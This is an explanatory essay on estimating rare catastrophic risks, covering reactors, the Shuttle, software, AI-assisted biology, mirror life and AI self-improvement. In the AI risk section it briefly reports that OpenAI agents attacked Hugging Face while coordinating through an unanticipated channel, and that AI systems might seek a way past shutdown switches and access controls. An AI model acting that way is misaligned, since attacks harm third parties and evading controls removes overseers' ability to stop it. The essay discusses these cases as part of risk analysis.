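Probabilistic risk assessment mainly uses two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as the loss of cooling water, and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and works forwards to the possible outcomes, depending on which safety systems fail.

Suppose that a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool it alone. Each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. Both draw water through the same valve, which sticks once in 100,000 attempts. Cooling fails if both pumps fail or if the valve sticks. If the pumps fail independently:

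*both pumps fail = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001*

That is one in a million, so the valve accounts for about 90 per cent of the risk. But two pumps from the same manufacturer, with the same maintenance crew and power cable, may well fail together. Engineers call this common-cause failure. If a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both:

*both pumps fail = (0.1 × 0.001) + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001*

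The calculated probability is now about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than before. A third identical pump would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too. The pumps now account for about 90 per cent of the risk, so an engineer who assumed that they fail independently would have replaced the valve and left most of the risk in place.

The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, supposes that each had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year. If they failed independently, the chance of losing exactly 12 in the same year would be about one in 100 billion. In March 2011 a single tsunami disabled 12 of them.

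### The Reactor Safety Study

American officials wanted a figure for the risk of a reactor disaster long before they had a reliable way to calculate one. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two estimates made for the Atomic Energy Commission in the mid-1960s. One found that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. The other put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year. The highest probabilities in the two estimates differed by a factor of 200,000.

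General Electric, which built reactors, and the commission's staff later disagreed about the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance. General Electric put it below one in 400 trillion, a figure that Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser to the commission, called "nonsense". The staff thought that shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 attempts, and a shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

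In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the risk of reactor accidents properly. About 60 people worked on the study for three years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. The study estimated one core melt in every 20,000 reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor operating for one year. With 100 plants running, it put an American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, compared with one in 4,000 for a road accident. It claimed that its accident probabilities were accurate to within a factor of about five.

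Reactors of the kind studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only rates above 1.5 per cent per reactor-year, so nearly all the evidence that core melts were less likely than that came from the fault trees.

After heavy criticism of the study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up an outside review in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. His group reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The group did not reject the method. According to the *TMI-2 Reports Summary*, the study still gave the most complete picture of reactor accident probabilities, and fault and event trees were the best tool available when analysts had adequate data. In early 1979 the NRC said it did not consider the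 study's figures for overall risk reliable. The NRC's own history says that the study's executive summary presented its low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty".

### Core damage since 1975

Two months after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, though little radiation escaped. An explosion destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl in 1986, and three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011.

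Analysts disagree about which other accidents to count. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) adds only a 1967 accident in Scotland. Raju leaves that one out but includes two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* also counts accidents at experimental reactors. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, the industry's own account, lists only the three famous accidents.

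| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | Over 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Raju, Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| World Nuclear Association | 3 | Over 20,000 | About 1 in 6,700 |

Raju calls it incorrect to count Fukushima as one accident, because all three reactors that melted down contributed to the total of reactor-years. Counting three is right for estimating how often a reactor melts down. But his statistical model assumes that accidents are independent, and these three meltdowns had the same cause, so one is the safer count for his test.

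Every frequency in the table exceeds the NRC's goal of less than one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. At WASH-1400's central estimate of one in 20,000, the reactor-years that Rose and Sweeting counted should have produced about 0.7 core melts, but they found four. Their 95 per cent range for the true rate runs from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548. That range excludes WASH-1400's central estimate but includes the top of its error range, 1 in 4,000.

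The comparison is also somewhat unfair to WASH-1400, which covered only the types of reactor then common in the United States. The reactors in Scotland and at Chernobyl had different designs. Excluding them leaves two accidents, where the study would have predicted at most 0.7. If the study's rate were right, the probability of two or more accidents would be up to 17 per cent. The central estimate was probably too low, but the record does not show that it was far off.

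Manufacturers have since claimed much lower rates. According to Raju, the French company Areva calculated one core-damage accident in 1.4 million reactor-years for its EPR design, and Westinghouse one in 2 million for its AP1000. Officials at India's nuclear operator gave one in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam.

Raju tested these claims with the Poisson formula, which applies to rare, independent events. If the true rate is *λ* accidents per reactor-year, the chance of exactly *n* accidents in *T* reactor-years is:

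*P(n) = (λT)ⁿ × e⁻ᵏ ÷ n!, where k = λT*

At Areva's rate, 15,247 reactor-years should produce about 0.01 accidents, but Raju counted eight. Starting from the assumption that all possible rates were equally likely, he calculated a probability of about 5 in 10²⁴ that the true rate is as low as Areva's figure. He rightly warns against taking such numbers literally. None of those reactor-years came from an EPR, and the chance that old reactors are a poor guide to new ones is far greater than 5 in 10²⁴.

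### Old accidents and new plants

The industry's defenders raise this point. Visualizing Energy, a university research group, notes that most core damage occurred in the industry's early years, much of it at experimental reactors, and that designs, operators and regulators have improved since. It also reports that the frequency of core damage in the United States fell fivefold between 1992 and 2005. But no American power reactor suffered core damage in those years, so the fall must be in the calculated risk, which gives little reassurance to people who distrust the calculations.

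The accident record partly supports the defenders. Raju's list has five accidents in roughly the first 5,000 reactor-years and only Fukushima in the next 10,000. The rate fell about tenfold if Fukushima counts as one accident, and about threefold if it counts as three. The later rate looks slightly lower than it should because the period starts just after an accident. The World Nuclear Association's total implies at least 5,200 more reactor-years since 2011 without another core melt. If the rate were still 1 in 3,700 reactor-years, the chance of going that long without one would be about a quarter.

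Rose and Sweeting looked for evidence of learning in smaller nuclear accidents, which are more numerous. In the longer of their two lists, the accident rate fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. The shorter list showed no clear improvement after the first 500 reactor-years. Both lists depend on which accidents became public. In the longer list, the American rate is more than three times that of other countries, perhaps only because Americans report more accidents.

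A three- or tenfold improvement is still far less than the manufacturers claim. By their figures, new plants are 700 to 5,000 times as safe as the average in Raju's count. He argues that gradual progress cannot explain so large a gain, because the figures still fail his test when he lets safety improve exponentially. But he capped the improvement at a factor of 50, which rules out a 700-fold gain almost by assumption. His analysis is strong evidence that ordinary learning has not made reactors this safe, but a radically better design could still have done so.

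Operating experience cannot confirm Areva's figure soon either. By the rule of three, confirmation would require about 4.2 million reactor-years without core damage, which would take more than 9,000 years even if all of the world's roughly 440 reactors were EPRs.

### Two losses in 135 Shuttle flights

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he observed, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

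The higher figure had some basis in experience. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket and accepted that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but he doubted that anyone could yet reach 1 in 1,000. The managers had no comparable record behind their figure, and they had come to accept the damage to booster seals seen on earlier flights.

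NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' rate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39 per cent. Two losses are enough to discredit the managers' estimate but too few to fix the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19.

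Near the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA's analysts used probabilistic risk assessment to reconstruct the risk of past flights. They put it at roughly 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and about 1 in 90 for the last. If this is right, even the engineers had been too optimistic about the Shuttle they were flying. The analysts had the advantage of knowing that a leaking seal or a piece of loose foam could destroy the vehicle. Their early figure may also be somewhat high. If each of the 24 flights before Challenger had carried a 1 in 10 risk, the chance of all of them returning safely would have been only about 8 per cent.

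### Software and the hours of testing required

Engineers can measure how fast pumps and rocket seals wear out. Software fails instead when it meets a situation that its programmers handled wrongly. Nobody can look up how often that will happen, so the obvious way to estimate the failure rate is to run the software and wait for it to fail.

Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure of an airliner's critical systems per billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible amount of testing could establish such a rate. By the rule of three, establishing it with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Ten thousand computers running in parallel would need 34 years. If the program failed and programmers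 fixed it, testing would have to start over.

Like the two pumps, separately written versions of a program can back each other up. If separate teams write three versions and the computer follows the majority, each version needs to be only moderately reliable, provided that they fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for independence in the 1980s with 27 versions of one program. In a million test cases, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could justify assuming independence for such low failure rates, and that measuring how often versions fail together would take as much testing as before.

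Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose that a tester starts with no preference between possible failure rates and then sees *s* hours of operation without a failure. The chance that the program will survive another *t* hours is:

*s ÷ (s + t)*

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. A tester with other evidence, such as a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, can reasonably expect better odds, but most of the confidence then comes from that evidence, which someone has to examine. Airliner software may well be as reliable as regulators require, but this is hard to show before the aircraft enters service.

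### What the method did achieve

WASH-1400 was more useful for finding weaknesses than for its estimates of total risk. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors contributed more to the risk. Kessler and Veser's *The Severe Reactor Accidents of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima* traces the 1979 accident to a routine disturbance, a fault in the water supply to the steam generators. A safety valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Wellock says the study had identified the main weaknesses behind the accident in advance, and that this restored its reputation.

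An engineer can use such a finding without trusting the overall probability. If a fault tree shows that one stuck valve can disable two safety systems, it is worth separating the systems whether the reactor would melt once in 2,000 years or once in 200,000. Rankings can also be wrong, as the example of the two pumps shows, but they depend less on what the analyst left out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgment to regulate plants.

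### Whether the method carries over to AI

Several researchers want AI developers to make similar calculations. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to describe the obstacles. The main one it identifies is that traditional risk assessment requires analysts to specify in advance most of the ways a system can fail. This is easier for a reactor, which has one main purpose and a limited number of parts, than for a general-purpose AI system, which may write software, advise a chemist or run other programs in settings its developers never considered.

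Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, add that nobody can divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates. An electrical engineer can combine the failure rates of generators, transformers and circuit breakers, but a neural network has no equivalent components. An AI system may also fail in new ways, and they compare assessing it to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, they coordinated through a channel that would have been missing from a fault tree based on the assumption that they were isolated.

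Reactor analysts also missed important paths to an accident, so the difference between AI and nuclear power is partly one of degree. But nuclear plants change slowly, so analysts could add a missed path after an accident and expect it to remain relevant for decades. An AI developer may replace a model before anyone finishes analysing it.

Wisakanto and colleagues propose a modified method in which assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to their causes. Then they place each risk in a broad probability band, often covering a factor of ten, and write down their assumptions. Jackson and colleagues call this approach "robust and defensible", though Wisakanto is a co-author of their paper. Broad bands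 avoid the false precision of a figure like 7.08 in 10 million, but a band can be as wrong as a single number if the assessors have missed an important path to harm.

Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed methods from other industries in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* and thought that fault and event trees alone may be too simple for catastrophic AI risks, which also depend on politics, competition and other social factors.

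Common-cause failure has a counterpart in AI. Most current models of AI risk treat their inputs as independent, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a system good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Suppose a cyberattack takes five steps and an AI system has a one-in-ten chance of completing each. The attack would succeed once in 100,000 attempts if the steps were independent, but once in ten if a single skill determined the outcome of all five. Modelling these dependencies takes a lot of work, because ten inputs form 45 possible pairs and experts would have to supply many of the values.

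The method is more promising where the steps are well known. Security specialists have catalogued the stages of a cyberattack, so analysts can estimate how much an AI system helps at each stage and where a defence would do most good. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions. If the same defence comes out best in all of them, that is useful to know even when their estimates of the total damage differ. Fault trees might also suit the ordinary equipment around an AI system, such as access controls and shutdown switches, provided that analysts allow for the system deliberately looking for a way past them.

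A total for all catastrophic risks from an AI system is much harder to defend. Any list of scenarios will be incomplete, so participants in the workshop thought that many current methods give something closer to a lower bound on the risk. Even that holds only if the analysts have not overestimated the risk from the scenarios they included. A regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough to release needs an upper bound. Reactor analysts could eventually check their totals against thousands of reactor-years of operation, but AI analysts have no comparable record of catastrophes, and their work is meant to prevent any from happening.

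## Experiments on new biotechnology

When no record of disasters exists, scientists can sometimes run an experiment instead. With a dangerous microbe, however, the most informative experiment may be to make it. In 2001 Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra reported that they had unintentionally made a deadlier form of mousepox, a virus that infects mice but not people. They had altered the virus as part of an effort to control plagues of mice in Australia by making the animals infertile. The altered virus killed mice of a strain that normally survives mousepox, as well as many mice that the team had recently vaccinated.

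The result alarmed biosecurity specialists because mousepox is related to smallpox. Nobody could test whether a human virus would respond the same way without the risk of creating the kind of virus they feared. As with the influenza experiments on ferrets, people had to guess how far a result in animals applied to humans.

Two other immunologists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued in the same journal that earlier research had made the outcome predictable. If they were right, the relevant findings existed, but the people running the experiment had not connected them. One surprise is weak evidence of how often surprises happen, since nobody has counted the altered viruses that turned out weaker than expected. But it shows that specialists can know a virus well and still miss the most important effect of changing it. A risk assessment they wrote beforehand would probably have missed it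 too.

### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing a harmless substitute. AI models now outscore experts on several written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could teach a beginner to make a dangerous virus. These tests do not measure whether a beginner could do the lab work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that screen out dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that represent the main stages of making a virus,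 using a harmless one. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This is weak evidence that AI did not help, because the comparison depends on only nine successes. Two more in the AI group would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed, and had chosen the size of the trial accordingly. They calculated that, at the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A four-in-five chance would have required roughly 300 people in each group.

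Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with AI having no effect or doubling the chance of success on a typical task, but a threefold improvement looks unlikely. The team devised this analysis only after the trial, which is a reason to give it less weight than the planned comparison.

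The smaller results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69 per cent kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and more people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers on a DNA assembly task. People who used AI heavily did no better at growing cells than people who used it little, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

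These findings apply to models from mid-2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model while the trial was running, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with newer models. The upper limit of 2.62 does not necessarily apply to those models, because it depends on how good the models are and how well people have learned to use them.

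### From a test result to a risk figure

Even a precise trial would not show how much more likely a disaster had become. Luca Righetti, who also worked on the novice trial, tried to estimate this for one narrow danger, an epidemic started deliberately by one person or a very small group. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses six steps to get from a capability test to a risk figure.

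1. Count the people with a given level of scientific training.
2. Estimate what share of them could make a suitable virus in a laboratory. A trial of AI help can inform this number.
3. Allow for those whom the police or other safeguards would stop.
4. Estimate what share of the rest would try in a given year, which Righetti puts at well under one in a million.
5. Estimate the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic, about 20 per cent.
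6. Estimate how many people the epidemic would kill, with 2.5 million as the central figure.

Righetti then supposes that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Without new safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90 per cent range for the 1 per cent estimate is 0.15 to 13 per cent. Eleven outside reviewers gave somewhat lower central estimates with similarly wide ranges. Most of the inputs come from judgement and a few historical cases, and no laboratory trial can measure how many people want to start an epidemic.

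The novice trial found no significant difference between the groups, but it is still informative about Righetti's threshold. From the published counts, the 95 per cent range for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the AI group, so an increase of 10 points from AI looks unlikely for those models and those novices. The trial was easier than the real task, because participants had an equipped laboratory and did each stage separately.

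A much smaller increase could still matter. Righetti assumes that about 1 per cent of science and engineering graduates could already make such a virus. If AI doubled the share of capable people at every level of training and changed nothing else, the yearly chance of an epidemic would also double, to 0.3 per cent. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent would take a trial with around 2,000 people in each group.

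### AI-designed viruses

Other AI systems design biological sequences instead of advising people. In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and their colleagues in California reported that AI models had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Some of these outgrew the natural virus they were based on. The models' developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data.

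This went considerably beyond what risk analysts could assume a year earlier. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024) said it was largely unproven that AI could produce designs that ordinary laboratory methods could not. The new viruses do not prove that it can, since enough rounds of conventional work might have produced them too. AI may matter more by reducing the number of rounds. The 2024 article describes a case in which machine learning gave a nearly 29-fold improvement over a conventional method, but the system took more than a year to develop. The version that did best on the first task did worst on a second, very similar one.

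A success rate of 16 in 300 for viruses that infect bacteria therefore does not measure how well such a system would design a virus that infects people. Measuring that directly would require building and testing the designs. The 2024 article argues that nobody should make agents predicted to be highly dangerous just to check the predictions, and accepts that people should therefore not expect a quantitative answer. Developers can extend a design tool to new organisms without such an answer.

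### The sceptics' case

Sceptics think a lack of information was never the main obstacle to building a biological weapon. The 2024 article rates making and testing a microbe as the hardest steps, and spreading it as harder than planning the attack. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo and failed, although it had money and trained scientists. The novice trial also supports the sceptics, because 144 of the 153 participants failed to complete the core tasks even with a free laboratory and two months of practice.

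The same trial suggests that specialists can misjudge which steps are hard. Many had thought that growing cells required skills learned in person from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group taught themselves to do it. The specialists also overestimated how many people would complete the other tasks.

Spreading the microbe is a bigger obstacle with anthrax than with a contagious virus, which can spread from the first few cases. It is still an obstacle with a virus, and Righetti expects four attacks in five to die out. On present evidence, the sceptics are probably right about complete beginners using the models of 2025. That conclusion does not extend to trained biologists, because they are better able to notice when a model is wrong and the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant experience.

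### Mirror life

For some dangers, researchers cannot answer the main question by studying a harmless stand-in. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Mirror life would consist of organisms made entirely of such molecules.

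No mirror organism exists, but scientists have taken early steps towards one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million in 2019 for research towards mirror cells. Nobody had yet assessed the risks thoroughly, as the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) acknowledges.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published an assessment of the danger from mirror bacteria, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Some of them had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. The paper starts from the fact that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, which would be reversed in mirror bacteria. In experiments, mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies, and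 they resisted being cut up, a process that helps the body identify an invader. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through the skin, lungs and gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host, whether a person, another animal or a plant.

Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to eat them. Mirror bacteria would find less food than ordinary bacteria because many nutrients have a handedness, but some common bacteria can grow on nutrients that have none. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread like an invasive species and cause fatal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They did not estimate the probability of this or put a bound on it.

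Some specialists think the mismatch could also protect the host. Bacteria with reversed molecules might be unable to attack the body in the usual ways, according to *Mirror life* (Government Office for Science, 2025), the notes from a meeting of experts that British officials held in January 2025. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger. The experts also said that some existing antibiotics would work against an infection, though nobody could treat a whole ecosystem with them.

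In the main ecological objection, *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues modelled how mirror organisms would compete for food and concluded that widespread establishment was "highly unlikely". Agashe, Binder and colleagues replied in *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"* (2026) that the likelihood of establishment depends on what kills bacteria. Most signatories of the reply had also signed the original warning.

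Whether mirror bacteria could spread in a lake depends partly on what kills the ordinary bacteria there. Suppose that for every 100 ordinary bacteria, 100 new ones appear each day and 100 die, 80 of them killed by viruses and predators. Mirror bacteria find less food, so only 40 new ones appear for every 100. They soon vanish if they die as fast as ordinary bacteria, but if viruses and predators don't kill them, only 20 die each day and the population grows.

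According to Agashe and colleagues, the models in the preprint also allow an invasion once they include causes of death that mirror bacteria would escape. The preprint treats heavy predation as a special case, while its critics cite evidence that it is normal in surface waters and fertile soils. The critics have the better argument on this point, but nobody has measured how fast a mirror bacterium would reproduce in a real lake.

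Pla-Mauri and colleagues also take the absence of mirror life in nature as a sign that it could not persist. Agashe and colleagues reply that evolution works by small steps and could not have reversed all of an organism's molecules at once. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays had already caused collisions like those in a collider many times, but as far as anyone knows, there has been no similar natural test of mirror bacteria.

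Researchers could narrow the uncertainty without making a mirror cell. Ecologists can measure what kills ordinary bacteria in different places. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), speakers suggested testing how animals or laboratory-grown tissues respond to mirror molecules. But a molecule does not multiply or evolve, so these tests cannot show how a living mirror cell would behave. The experts at the British meeting thought many of the risks would remain unknown unless mirror life came into being.

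Creating mirror life could itself be the accident. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) warns that containment may become impossible as soon as the first attempt succeeds. Adamala and colleagues note that scientists could make mirror bacteria dependent on something absent from nature, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and somebody else could remove it. If a feeble strain died out in the laboratory, that would be little evidence that a hardier one would do the same, and other people could then copy the method.

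An escape might also go unnoticed at first, because current disease surveillance detects only ordinary biological molecules. In *Circularly polarised luminescence (CPL) as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, MacKenzie, Black and Pal (2026) propose a light-based method for detecting a threat they consider unlikely but severe.

### What scientific bodies had concluded by late 2026

Official bodies mostly accepted the warning. The World Health Organization said in February 2026 that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and seemed to offer few benefits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief for the Secretary-General, calls the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". It calls for governments to agree on limits before anyone can build such an organism. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended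 a precautionary moratorium, according to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have refused to fund work aimed at creating mirror life.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the World Health Organization relied heavily on the 2024 assessment and did not make its own. The National Academies workshop reached no consensus. Speakers there said that significant evidence was lacking and that experts held widely different views of the threat.

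Estimates of how long it will take to create mirror life also vary. Adamala and colleagues expected it to take at least a decade, while *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of ten to 30 years. There was some agreement at the British meeting on "at least decades", but participants could not exclude a breakthrough that would make it possible sooner.

People who disagree about the size of the danger can still oppose making mirror bacteria if the benefits are small. The main proposed use is to produce mirror-image drugs. Adamala and colleagues argue that chemists can make such molecules by other means. The British experts were less confident, because chemists cannot yet make some of the most promising molecules in large quantities.

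## Measurements and models of how fast AI can improve itself

Most specialists expect mirror bacteria to be at least ten years away, so governments have some time to agree on limits. People disagree about how much time there is to do the same for AI systems that help build their successors. Suppose a developer notices the first sign of a dangerous ability and needs six months to build and test a safeguard. If the ability takes two years to become dangerous, the safeguard will be ready in time. If AI has sped up research so much that the ability becomes dangerous in four months, the same safeguard will come too late.

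The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* points out that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure what AI systems can do, assess the risks and test protections. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that recursive self-improvement would also keep shortening the time for checking each new system.

### A growth model with one exponent

Let *S* stand for the level of a developer's software, meaning how much its AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power. If those systems do the research, better software also brings more research effort. Extra effort speeds up progress, but researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each further advance takes more work. A simple growth model combines the two effects:

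*growth rate of S = k × Sᵈ*

Here *k* is a constant, and *d* is the gain from extra effort minus the loss as new ideas get harder to find. If a 1 per cent rise in *S* raises the growth rate by 0.7 per cent through extra effort, but lowers it by 0.5 per cent because new ideas are harder to find, then *d* is 0.2.

When *S* doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2ᵈ, so each doubling takes 2⁻ᵈ times as long as the one before. Progress slows down if *d* is negative and speeds up if it is positive. Starting from a first doubling of 12 months, the model gives these times:

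| *d* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | All five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 20.9 months | 81 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 60 months |
| 0.2 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 46 months |
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 3.0 months | 34 months |

In every row, the developer would have finished or nearly finished two doublings after two years. If measurements of the second doubling could be wrong by 20 per cent, nobody could reliably use them to distinguish *d* = −0.2 from *d* = 0.2. The difference is obvious by the fifth doubling, but at *d* = 0.5 that doubling takes three months, only slightly longer than the 11 weeks that outside investigators spent assessing a single developer in 2026.

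No positive value of *d* can last forever. At 0.5, for example, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case of infinitely many doublings in a finite time. They are more interested in "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up even if the developer adds no staff or computing power. In the simple model, this means *d* is above zero, at least for a while.

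They also show why the acceleration might last only a while. If training an AI system involves two processes and AI can improve only one, then once that process costs almost nothing, the other accounts for nearly all of the total cost and further improvement hardly matters. Some processes also have a natural limit. For example, software that already uses a chip at half its theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. Davidson and Houlden therefore treat the distance to the limits of software as a separate quantity when they estimate how large an acceleration could become.

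### The return to research

Whether *d* is positive depends on whether the effect of extra effort outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Economists often divide the first by the second and call the result the return to research. If AI did all the research, and doubling the software doubled the effort, a return above 1 would mean that progress speeds up.

Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the evidence from past software progress made such an explosion plausible. If AI automated AI research, they wrote, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. When progress is steady, researchers can estimate the return on research effort by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of that effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples every year, which means that reaching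 a given capability takes a third as much computing power as the year before. They assume that research effort also triples, since both staff and the chips available for experiments have grown at about that rate. This makes the return exactly 1, on the border between progress slowing down and speeding up.

The same paper also lists other published estimates of progress in efficiency, from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building an AI system. Assuming the same growth in effort, these estimates imply a return between about 0.4 and 2.1. The historical data therefore do not settle whether *d* would be positive even if AI did all the research.

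At present AI does only some of it, so the feedback is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, to estimate how much weaker. Their calculation works roughly as follows.

1. Tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points to the index.
2. It also uses up easy ideas, so research productivity has to triple as well if progress is not to slow down.
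3. Productivity triples over 7 points if each point raises it by about 15 per cent.
4. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of only about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. Over 7 points, productivity would not quite double.

They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger. The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold and nothing else changes, the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so total effort may be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold.

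Two of the paper's authors described the calibration as "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026), the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack and supported the paper. They thought several bottlenecks might cause an acceleration to die out, but they did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The compute bottleneck

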